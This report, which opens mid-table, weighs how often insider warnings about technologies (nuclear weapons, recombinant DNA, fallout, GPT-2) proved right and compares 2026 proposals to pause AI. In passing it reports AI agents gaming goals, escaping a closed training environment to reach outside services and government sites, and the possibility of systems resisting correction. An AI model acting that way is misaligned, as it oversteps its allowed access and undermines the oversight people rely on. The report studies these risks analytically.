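| Franck Report | A nuclear arms race | Soviet parity within ten years |
| Fleming | Deadly resistant infections | Resistance in sore-throat bacteria |
| Fallout | Uninhabitable land; cancers | Inherited disease |
| Heritable editing | Hidden genetic damage | A backlash against other gene therapy |
| AI | Gaming of goals; hacking; escapes; faster AI research | |
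| Ignition, engineered bacteria, replicators, GPT-2 | | The main harm in each (four claims) |

Ten of these nineteen claims came true, or 53%. The formula gives an interval of 32% to 73%, but this is too narrow because claims within one warning tend to be right or wrong together. The result also depends heavily on AI, which accounts for four of the ten successes. Without AI, six of fifteen claims came true, or 40%. Splitting the AI warning into more claims could raise the total without any new evidence.

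Each of the five warnings in the table that proved right about the main harm also included a prediction that failed. Insiders have been better at recognising that a technology is dangerous than at predicting who will be hurt and how.

The responses to the alarms show a clearer pattern. Four of the five alarms that proved right drew too weak a response, and the fifth led to a treaty that came late. The responses to all five mistaken fears, including the one about the collider, were appropriate. The only clearly excessive measure was the American suspension of virus research in 2025. This pattern is partly a matter of definition, since no response can be too weak for a hazard that does not exist. But governments or scientists could have overreacted to the mistaken fears, and they mostly responded instead with a calculation, an experiment or a delay of some months.

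### Mazur's 31 health warnings

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied a larger sample to find out whether people can tell early on how seriously to take a new warning. He took 31 cases, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a collection of public controversies about technology that Edward Lawless had published in 1977. They include thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays and the food additive MSG, according to RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004).

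Mazur then compared each warning with the scientific evidence from the following thirty to fifty years. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he judged 18 valid and 13 not. That is 58% valid, with a Wilson interval of 41% to 74%.

This sample is more trustworthy than the nine insider alarms in one respect. Lawless assembled it when it was still unclear whether many of the warnings were right, so he could not favour the ones that later came true. It has a different bias, because he collected warnings that became public disputes and missed any that the press ignored.

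Mazur's 58% is close to the 56% for insiders, but many of his warnings came from government agencies or campaigners, and he found that the source of a warning affected its chances of being right. Both samples also include fallout from nuclear tests. With only nine insider cases, the close match is partly luck.

### Why Hansen and Tickner found only four false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study for the European Environment Agency, seems to contradict Mazur. For an earlier volume on neglected warnings, the agency's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none that were suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly. They went through books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false positive, meaning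 a government measure against a danger that did not exist.

A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. The phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means a confidence of at least 67%. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's class | Cases | Example |
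|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| No government took measures | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, limits on irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease. The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can hurt people. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine against an epidemic that never came. By mid-December, health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The illness was more common among vaccinated people than among the unvaccinated.

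Mazur examined 31 warnings and found that 13, or 42%, were mistaken. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 accusations of overreaction and found that four, or about 5%, were justified. Both figures can be right because they are shares of different things. The 5% does not depend on the total number of warnings, so it cannot show how often warnings are wrong.

Their standard of proof also leaves out many alarms that most people would call false. No large study supported the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but the claim does not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. If all eleven alarms without government measures were groundless, they and the four accepted cases would make fifteen false alarms against 28 real risks, or 35% false, which is much closer to Mazur's figure. This assumption overstates the number of false alarms, because one of the eleven was about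 the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

The list credits seven of its cases to Mazur's book, and Hansen and Tickner accepted none of them. They excluded laundry detergents and the spray Chemical Mace because no government had acted. They judged the risks from MSG and from mercury in fish to be real, so the disagreement is not only about definitions.

Hansen and Tickner's rule would have a similar effect on the eighteen insider alarms. Four were mistaken, but only one of those, the fear of escaping engineered bacteria, led to government restrictions, and the evidence in that case is strong enough for their test. The same set of alarms therefore has four false ones out of nine by Mazur's method and one out of eighteen by a method like Hansen and Tickner's.

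Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between", but their sample cannot support this, because nobody has counted all the precautionary measures that governments have taken. Their classification is also open to dispute. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) contained an earlier version. In a reply, *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox objected that this version labelled highly uncertain risks as real. He wrote that it sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. If he is right, some of the 28 cases classed as real risks belong among the undecided cases or the false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

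Hansen and Tickner's study shows that complaints about overreaction are often wrong. In about a third of the cases, they judged that critics had dismissed a real danger.

### AI Impacts' search for early action

The third outside sample measures something different from the other two. AI Impacts looked for cases in which people worked on a severe and complex problem decades in advance, with little support from other scientists and no way to learn from mistakes as they went. Its researcher found leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward for good suggestions. He rated 20 leads on seven criteria, giving most weight to how early people acted and how little feedback they had.

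He found no clear example, though six cases might qualify after more research. Some of the 20 warnings were about real dangers, such as Hurricane Katrina, which did not qualify because planners could learn from earlier hurricanes. The list also includes preparations for a religious apocalypse and Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb*, which rested on poor predictions.

The result is still relevant to how far the record of past alarms applies to AI. The cases averaged only 3.8 on a scale where 10 means almost no feedback. AI Impacts suggests two explanations. People preparing for a danger may nearly always get some feedback, in which case those preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. Or AI may be unusual, in which case past successes are a poor guide. The incidents of July 2026 favour the first explanation for hacking and escapes, but they are weaker evidence about a system that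 could prevent people from correcting it.

### The alarms that are missing

These counts include only warnings that somebody remembered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what researchers have taken from the atomic age, and those researchers return repeatedly to a few episodes, such as the failures of secrecy and of the 1946 American plan for international control. There is no similar literature about a physicist who wrongly feared some minor reaction in 1950. Leaving out forgotten false alarms probably makes insiders look more accurate than they were.

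Writers with a case to make also choose their examples. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, begins with failed predictions of doom, including Bertrand Russell's odds of three to one against human survival to the end of the century and Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls how well early arguments about powerful AI held up, though he also mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists whose forecasts went badly wrong. Neither list is a representative sample. Russell's forecast also would not count as an insider alarm, because he was a philosopher rather than a nuclear physicist.

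A correct warning can look false when people heed it and prevent the harm. This prevention paradox has done little to distort the verdicts on the four mistaken insider alarms, because the feared harm also failed to appear where nobody took precautions. It matters more for open cases such as mirror bacteria, where a correct alarm may never be recognized as correct.

An early count, by contrast, makes insiders look too accurate, because correct alarms tend to be settled first. A disaster can confirm a warning in a day, but people may need decades of experience to be confident that a harm will not come. Several of the nine open cases may therefore eventually prove false.

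Some warnings never reach the public because scientists fear for their reputations. The philosopher Huw Price co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk partly to make such subjects respectable. His *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) describes a "reputation trap", in which a topic is so disreputable that anyone who examines it with an open mind becomes disreputable too. Colleagues then ignore the evidence because of the topic's reputation, which never improves because nobody respectable works on it. Price argues that this is dangerous when wrongly dismissing an idea could be catastrophic, and he proposes a rule of thumb, "High stakes/low bar".

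Price's main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can release useful energy near room temperature. It is weak evidence for missed dangers because it concerns a possible benefit and nobody has yet produced an experiment that reliably works on demand. In 2015 Price thought the field would soon be mainstream, but he later admitted that progress had been much slower. His argument is more convincing as an account of incentives. Grandjean (2005) describes similar incentives in toxicology, where the field demands confirming evidence and so punishes false alarms more than missed hazards.

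When scientists don't publish their worries, the share of alarms that came true can be biased in either direction. Published warnings will be more accurate than private worries if scientists keep quiet mostly when their evidence is thin. But if they keep quiet mostly when a danger sounds strange, some of the missing warnings may be correct and important. In either case, the share of alarms that came true doesn't measure how many hazards went without an alarm.

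### How far the estimate could move

Nobody knows how large these biases are, but it is easy to calculate how they would change the count of five out of nine.

| Assumption | Borne out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| History has forgotten four more false alarms | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Precautions averted one harm now judged unreal | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Scientists kept quiet about three real hazards | 8 of 12 | 67% |
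| All nine open cases prove false | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| All nine open cases prove true | 14 of 18 | 78% |

If we add the four forgotten false alarms and assume that all nine open cases prove false, 5 out of 22 alarms were right, or 23%. The share would fall to a few per cent only if many more false alarms had been forgotten. With forty forgotten insider warnings, it would be 5 out of 49 settled cases, or about 10%. It is possible that so many casual worries were forgotten, but less likely for warnings serious enough that researchers published them or asked colleagues to stop work.

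It is therefore plausible that about half of prominent insider alarms about harms that people would survive to record were right. The true figure could be as low as a quarter or as high as four fifths. That range is enough to reject the views that such warnings are nearly always hysterical or that insiders are nearly always right. The rough rate is a starting point for judging a new alarm before examining the evidence for it, but, as Resources says of Mazur's results, the odds are not a reliable guide to specific cases.

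### Why extinction has no base rate

The rate of one half does not apply to warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record in the table that one had come true. Three of the settled fears were about the destruction of all life or of the Earth: the burning atmosphere, the runaway replicators and the collider. None came true, but survivors would always find that result, however dangerous such technologies were.

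Some researchers have looked for substitutes. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares AI that surpasses humans with several groups of past events, such as earlier threatening inventions, known natural dangers, and the arrival of a more intelligent species. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them.

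The comparison with inventions shows why the range is so wide. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the observed rate is zero, but the next one could still carry some risk. Freitas-Groff uses a standard adjustment that starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival, which gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for the next invention. That is about 6% with seven past inventions and 0.6% with eighty, so the answer depends on how many inventions count as threatening. Starting with one imaginary case of each kind, which is equally conventional, would nearly double both figures. Freitas-Groff says that such estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption and offers them as a place to begin.

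Trusting the forecasters with the best records does not solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, while experienced forecasters gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

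Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why past scores cannot settle such a disagreement. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. A second is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The second forecaster could still have an excellent record. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first came out ahead.

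The lack of a base rate does not make the risk small. The physicists of 1942 had no past cases to show whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so they studied how nitrogen behaves. Researchers who want to know whether AI could cause extinction likewise have to study what the systems can do and whether people can control them.

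## What separated sound alarms from mistaken ones

The physicists of 1942 could study nitrogen, but most people who hear a warning cannot do the science themselves, so it would help them if sound warnings looked different from mistaken ones at the start. Of the nine insider alarms with a known outcome, five proved right (fission bombs, the nuclear arms race, penicillin resistance, fallout and heritable editing) and four were mistaken (the burning atmosphere, engineered bacteria, self-replicating machines and GPT-2). The table shows how many alarms in each group had each of seven features, with one example from each group.

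| Feature | Right (of 5) | Mistaken (of 4) | Had it and was right | Had it and was mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had already demonstrated the mechanism | 4 | 1 | Penicillin resistance | GPT-2 |
| Harm needed no accident, only people willing to use the result | 5 | 1 | Fission bombs | GPT-2 |
| A fairly cheap, decisive test was possible | 2 | 3 | Fission bombs | Burning atmosphere |
| Nature had already run a similar experiment | 1 | 3 | Fallout | Burning atmosphere |
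| The claim was specific and tied to a date or event | 1 | 2 | Arms race | Burning atmosphere |
| Independent experts checked it | 4 | 3 | Fallout | Engineered bacteria |
| The warner stood to lose by it | 3 | 2 | Fallout | Engineered bacteria |

Several of these judgements could go the other way, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows how the cases ended.

The sound alarms, except Szilard's, rested on mechanisms that had already been observed. Fleming had seen bacteria become resistant, and reactors were already running on a chain reaction when Franck's committee wrote. The mistaken alarms were about events nobody had seen, such as air burning by fusion or a gut bacterium spreading a tumour virus. Nobody had yet measured the neutrons when Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie, but MIRI's *New report* (2015), from an institute that studies AI risk, still credits him with predicting a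 bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

Describing a danger vividly does not show that it is real. Grace notes that the scientists of 1974 often called their fears speculative, though the fears were also very concrete and involved particular organisms that somebody could soon make with existing equipment.

An alarm that is easy to test can be settled early, but ease of testing does not indicate whether the alarm is sound. Szilard and Fermi needed only weeks to find the neutrons released by fission, and Bethe needed little longer to show that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

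Some feared harms can be checked against what already happens in nature. Stars do not explode the way the bomb physicists feared the air might, and living cells copy themselves without consuming the planet. DNA also often moves between organisms in nature, as Grace points out, although biologists did not know this at the time of Asilomar. But Willard Libby wrongly dismissed the carbon-14 from bombs because cosmic rays had always made it. A comparison with nature can rule out a harm that everyone would have noticed, such as a burning planet, but not one that grows with the dose, because natural background radiation may already be causing cancers that nobody can trace.

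Precision makes a warning easier to check but no more likely to be true. All nine warnings named a particular harm, but only the Franck Report gave a number of years. The fear of igniting the atmosphere came with an exact moment, the first explosion, and Drexler gave his imaginary machines a copying time of 1,000 seconds.

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser who co-wrote a book about neglected warnings, thinks people with a sound warning invite others to refute it. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he said they give their data to other experts and say "prove me wrong", and nobody can. Paul Berg's fear about his own tumour-virus experiment would have passed this test in 1971, but it was mistaken. Failing to refute a fear is much weaker evidence than confirming it, as Joliot's group confirmed Szilard's by finding the neutrons he had feared.

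Self-interest did not reliably separate sound alarms from mistaken ones. Sakharov opposed his own government's tests and was right. Berg gave up an experiment over a fear that proved mistaken, while Edward Lanphier's company stood to gain from a warning that proved correct. Self-interest may have more influence on which dangers scientists notice. Grace reports that Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all described colleagues who considered their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Robert Pollack, who first challenged Berg, admitted that he would probably have explained his worry away if it had threatened his own work.

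### Deliberate use and accidents

All three warnings about accidents in the table were mistaken, while five of the six about deliberate acts were right. This is the clearest pattern in the table, but the deliberate acts fall into two different situations.

| How the harm would come about | Right | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile use | Fission bombs, arms race | GPT-2 |
| Side effect of intended use | Penicillin resistance, fallout, heritable editing | None |
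| Accident | None | Burning atmosphere, engineered bacteria, self-replicating machines |

Warnings about hostile use were right in two of three cases, and other warnings in three of six. With so few cases, that difference isn't meaningful. Most of the pattern comes from harms that were side effects of what people intended to do. Doctors were trying to cure patients and governments were testing bombs, and both continued long after the harm had begun.

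Three more warnings about hostile use are still unresolved: those about hydrogen bombs, engineered biological weapons and the mousepox method. Governments built the first two but are not known to have used them against people. Scientists have therefore been better at predicting that somebody would build a weapon than that somebody would use it.

One likely reason is that people who want a weapon keep trying until it works, whereas an accident requires several unlikely steps to happen by chance. According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), the Soviet leadership decided in about 1972, before Berg's committee had met, to base a weapons programme on genetic engineering. Some Soviet biologists encouraged the decision. Their field had fallen behind, and they used its military promise to bring the new methods into the country.

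This does not mean that warnings about accidents are generally wrong, because laboratory accidents have killed people:

- In 1937 Abram Berlin, a Soviet weapons researcher, caught plague during a vaccine experiment without knowing it. Zilinskas describes how he travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died.
- In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after working one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. The Hoover Institution notes that WHO inspectors had already told the laboratory its conditions were unsafe.
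- In 1979 a secret Soviet weapons plant released anthrax spores by mistake and killed 66 people.

All three accidents involved natural microbes known to be deadly, while the mistaken warnings were about kinds of accident nobody had ever seen. The warning about modified influenza, which is still unresolved, falls between the two because the virus would be new but laboratory infections are familiar. That the three earlier accident warnings were wrong is therefore little reason to dismiss this one.

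### Mazur's signs of a valid warning

Mazur found that the source mattered most in separating true from false warnings among the 31 health warnings he studied. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. According to Resources, warnings that appeared in isolation were also true more often than those that appeared amid other health scares, while efforts to attract publicity made no difference.

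Rachel Carson was right that DDT harmed wildlife, even though her warning had two signs of a mistaken alarm. She wrote as a citizen rather than as a research scientist, and her readers remembered a false alarm about cranberries as well as a true one about thalidomide.

The sign about sources is of little use for comparing insiders with one another, because nearly all of them are scientists at recognised institutions. It may also depend on evidence from people already exposed, which insiders often lack. Mazur studied products and practices already in use, such as birth control pills and fluoridated water, whereas insiders often warn about experiments that nobody has done. The closest equivalent for them is a demonstrated mechanism, which was also more common among the sound alarms.

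Isolation from public concerns is also a poor guide to whether insiders' alarms are sound. The 1974 alarm about engineered bacteria was mistaken, as Mazur's finding would suggest, because it came during a wave of environmental and anti-war activism, three years after the film *The Andromeda Strain* had shown a deadly microbe in a laboratory. But the fallout warnings were right even though they also came at a time of widespread fear, and the physicists who worried in secret about burning the atmosphere were wrong.

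As in Mazur's sample, publicity seems unrelated to whether an insider's warning was right. The warnings about heritable gene editing and GPT-2 both made headlines, but only the one about gene editing was right.

### Seven features and nine cases

If we compare a few cases on many features, some feature will probably seem to matter by chance. Building a rule around such peculiarities is called overfitting, and the rule fits those cases well but fails on new ones.

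If accident warnings are as likely to be true as other warnings, the three accident warnings are a random three of the nine. Of the 84 ways to choose three warnings from nine, four contain only mistaken ones, so the chance of a pattern this strong is 4/84, or about 5%. If seven unrelated features each had that chance, the probability that at least one would show such a pattern is 1 − (80/84)⁷, or 29%.

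The pattern also depends on every case.

| Change to the nine cases | Accident warnings that were mistaken | Chance of a pattern at least this strong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 5% |
| Drop any one accident warning | 2 of 2 | 11% |
| Drop any one warning that was right | 3 of 3 | 7% |
| Drop GPT-2 | 3 of 3 | 2% |
| Count heritable editing as an accident | 3 of 4 | 17% |

Heritable editing could reasonably count as an accident, since He Jiankui edited the embryos on purpose but did not mean to damage them. Reclassifying this one case more than triples the chance that the pattern is luck.

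Medical statisticians have a rule of thumb for this problem. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* divides the number of cases in the smaller outcome group by the number of quantities a model has to estimate. Here, with four mistaken alarms and seven quantities, the ratio is about 0.6. *How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model* cites a recommended minimum of 10, which would require 70 mistaken alarms and at least as many sound ones. The same paper counts every feature that researchers tried, so dropping the five weaker ones would not improve the ratio.

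A rule that sorts all nine cases correctly is easy to invent, but it may not work for new ones. One such rule is to believe a warning if the harm needs no accident and the subject is not a computer program. The second condition is needed only to fit GPT-2, and applying it would mean dismissing every warning about AI because of one program from 2019.

Clarke and his co-author R. P. Eddy listed 24 factors for recognising a neglected warning. According to *Warnings*, Garber's (2017) review of their book, these include the warner's off-putting personality and a disaster that has never happened before. Szilard had an off-putting personality, and General Groves once wanted to imprison him. But Watson, who heckled the organisers at Asilomar, was just as difficult, and he was right that the danger was small.

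The book's historical examples, such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, are disasters that happened. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the "golden rule" that researchers should not choose cases by their outcome. Without examples of mistaken warnings, nobody can tell whether those warnings had the same 24 factors. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blog by a professional investor, makes this objection to the book's chapter on the banking crisis. The investor writes that thousands of equally competent people warn that some company is in trouble, and that the correct warnings look too much like the others to tell apart.

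According to a summary on adambrown.info, the political scientist Arend Lijphart suggested that researchers with many variables and few cases either find more cases or use fewer variables. More cases are hard to find here. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counted at least two occasions when scientists had called for a moratorium and a meeting to sort out the issues, plus several other possible examples.

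The two features that most separated sound alarms from mistaken ones were a demonstrated mechanism and harm that didn't require an accident. They overlap almost completely, since all three accident warnings also relied on mechanisms that nobody had demonstrated. It is safer to treat them as one question: does the harm depend on an unlikely event of a kind nobody has seen? If so, that is a modest reason to doubt the warning, but not enough to dismiss it without examining it.

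### Applying the question to AI

The AI warnings differ in this respect. Warnings that AI systems would game their goals came true, as the pattern would suggest. Researchers had seen small programs do this before companies built today's agents, and the harm required only that companies train and run the models as they intended.

The warning about extinction is harder to classify. It resembles the fallout warning, because the danger would be a side effect of something companies are doing deliberately. But it also resembles the 1974 fear of engineered bacteria, because the harm would require several steps, and nobody has seen the later ones. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not demonstrate that a model could defeat every attempt to stop it. The past cases therefore support taking damage from AI agents seriously, but they are little help in estimating the odds of extinction.

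### Why some responses fell short

Whether people responded well depended less on the evidence than on how many of them had to cooperate. Of the nineteen warnings, including the collider scare, nine drew a fitting response, nine drew a response that was too weak for at least part of the time, and one, about mousepox, has no verdict. In eight of the nine fitting cases, a single organisation or a small field could do what was needed without falling behind a rival. Among the nine weak cases, that was true only of modified viruses, where the US government could have set stricter conditions on its own funding. Fallout was the exception among the fitting cases because rival governments had to agree, but each could detect the other's tests.

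Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found a similar pattern in six cases where researchers or companies restrained themselves. Restraint was more likely in a small field, when respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported it, and when the government seemed ready to step in. This pattern has a clearer explanation than the one about accidents, but it also comes from a few cases whose outcomes were already known.

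Clarke told MIT News that organisations often fail to act because several people share the responsibility. Antibiotic resistance had this problem globally, since every country could leave the work to the others. Szilard got a hearing from President Roosevelt in 1939, but MIRI concludes that the committee Roosevelt set up does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American bomb project.

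Commercial interests have had mixed effects. Grace found that biotechnology companies followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to comply. But Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products ended interest in banning the research. Cobb concludes that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a business. Starting early is not enough, though, since biologists debated heritable editing before it became a business and the response was still too weak.

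The American suspension of virus research in 2025 is the only response that was clearly excessive, because it was too broad, and one case is not enough to show a pattern. Berg's committee kept its list short in 1974, partly because the members thought other scientists would be more likely to accept it.

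## What the record implies for proposals to pause AI

In 1974 Paul Berg's committee asked scientists to put off only two types of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, all of them complied. People who want AI to slow down disagree about how much to ask for. The measures range from a two-week wait inside one company to a proposed worldwide halt on developing or selling the most capable models.

### The proposals in December 2026

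On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but thinks companies must slow down enough to steer safely. He proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, third-party evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a way to pace the most advanced models.

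Under the speed limit, the most specific part, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

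*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long these measures would delay advances in AI. A wait of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in pretraining gains only two or three days, because other research continued. These are middle values from very uncertain forecasts.

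Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a delay can use up much of one company's lead while hardly slowing the field.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that gives every correct next word a probability of one quarter would score 4.

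*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check on the companies, or set a penalty. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if companies later agree on numbers, but until they do, there is no specific limit for anyone to break.

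Others want a complete pause. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. He says that he used to favour narrow technical rules but that the companies blocked them for years.

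The broadest demand dates from 29 September, when civil society groups called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the size of the coalition. The text, which appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), sets five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

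- independent experts certify models before release
- companies disclose safety spending and serious incidents
- companies are legally liable for harm to human rights and the environment
- governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict controls apply in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Several measures are before the US Congress, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), one bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Reason criticised it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

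Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump has said the United States will not be "putting on brakes". By contrast, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, describes an appeal by 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body.

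### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has already stopped training twice. According to Condon, it halted development in July after the attack on Hugging Face. In mid-August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety. By 28 August, OpenAI was training a model much more powerful than Astra.

The second pause came in September, after agents had again reached outside services from a closed training environment. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. Condon dates the decision to pause to 25 September, which would make the pause six days long. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after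 security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened security and barred internet access during training.

### Earlier pauses and the new proposals compared

The first six rows of the table are pauses that took place, and the last five are proposals.

| Pause | Scope | Length | Who could defect | How others could tell | What people learned, or hope to learn | What ended it, or would end it |
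|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | All tests by three countries | Almost 3 years | Any of the three; France never joined | Instruments could detect many distant explosions | That they could not agree on inspections | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | 7 months | Any well-equipped laboratory | Word would spread in a small field | How to grade experiments by risk | Safety rules from Asilomar |
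| Pig-tissue transplants, 1997 | US trials in patients | Until companies had a virus test | Hospitals abroad | Regulators had to approve each trial | How to test patients for the virus | The test |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012 | Making it more contagious in mammals | 12 months | Laboratories that had not signed | Only the researchers' word | Little about the size of the risk | Safety advice and national rules |
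| Modified viruses, 2014 | US funding for some work on three kinds of virus | About 3 years | Private and foreign laboratories | NIH controlled the grants | A disputed estimate of the risk | A panel to review proposals |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training its latest models | 6 to 11 days | Rivals, which had not joined | Only the company's word | How agents had reached the internet | Tighter security |
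| Waiting period (Amodei) | Using a new model to build the next | 60 to 90 days per model | Companies outside US law | Evaluators inside each company | How the new model behaves | The date, unless an agency extends it |
| Capability limits (Altman and Brockman) | Models above each threshold | Until a company has safeguards | Any company | Undecided | Whether people can still monitor the models | Proof of safeguards |
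| Research pause (AI Futures Project) | AI research and development | Until talks with China succeed or fail | China | Whatever a deal provides | How to build safe AI | A deal, or failed talks |
| Training pause (Hendrycks) | The biggest training runs | Indefinite | Other countries, hidden projects | Monitoring of large computers | How to make existing models secure | No fixed condition |
| Global moratorium (civil society) | Developing, deploying and selling frontier AI | Until five conditions hold | Any country or company | Independent regulators | Whether models meet safety standards | The five conditions |

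The earlier pauses gave people time to write rules but were much less useful for finding out how large the danger was. Only the pig-tissue pause ended because researchers had developed a way to check for the hazard. The mouse experiments on tumour viruses came too late to help end the 1974 pause.

The pig-tissue pause is therefore the best model for AI. Trials stopped because a test was missing, and they resumed one at a time once companies had it. Altman and Brockman's proposal has the same structure, because the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Useful work could be done during Hendrycks's pause, but no particular result would end it. The civil society moratorium would end when its conditions were met, but they cover so much law in so many countries that it could last for decades.

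A pause can also postpone harm without preventing it. In the two years after the nuclear test pause collapsed, the two superpowers released about 60% of the energy of all atmospheric tests. AI companies could likewise use a training pause to collect chips and ideas, then move faster when it ended. Amodei's waiting period has less of this problem because it applies to every new model.

### How far AI resembles recombinant DNA

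Supporters of an AI pause often cite the Asilomar conference, where scientists who had paused some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. When that pause began in 1974, any well-equipped laboratory could have ignored it. Far fewer organisations can train a frontier AI model, because training takes huge data centres, so an AI agreement would need fewer signatories.

But the few companies involved are close rivals. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, calls this a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Gene editing is only a partly encouraging precedent, because although most scientists held back from editing babies, He Jiankui did it anyway. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A biologist who waited seven months in 1974 might have lost a publication to a rival,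 but nearly all the likely rivals were waiting too.

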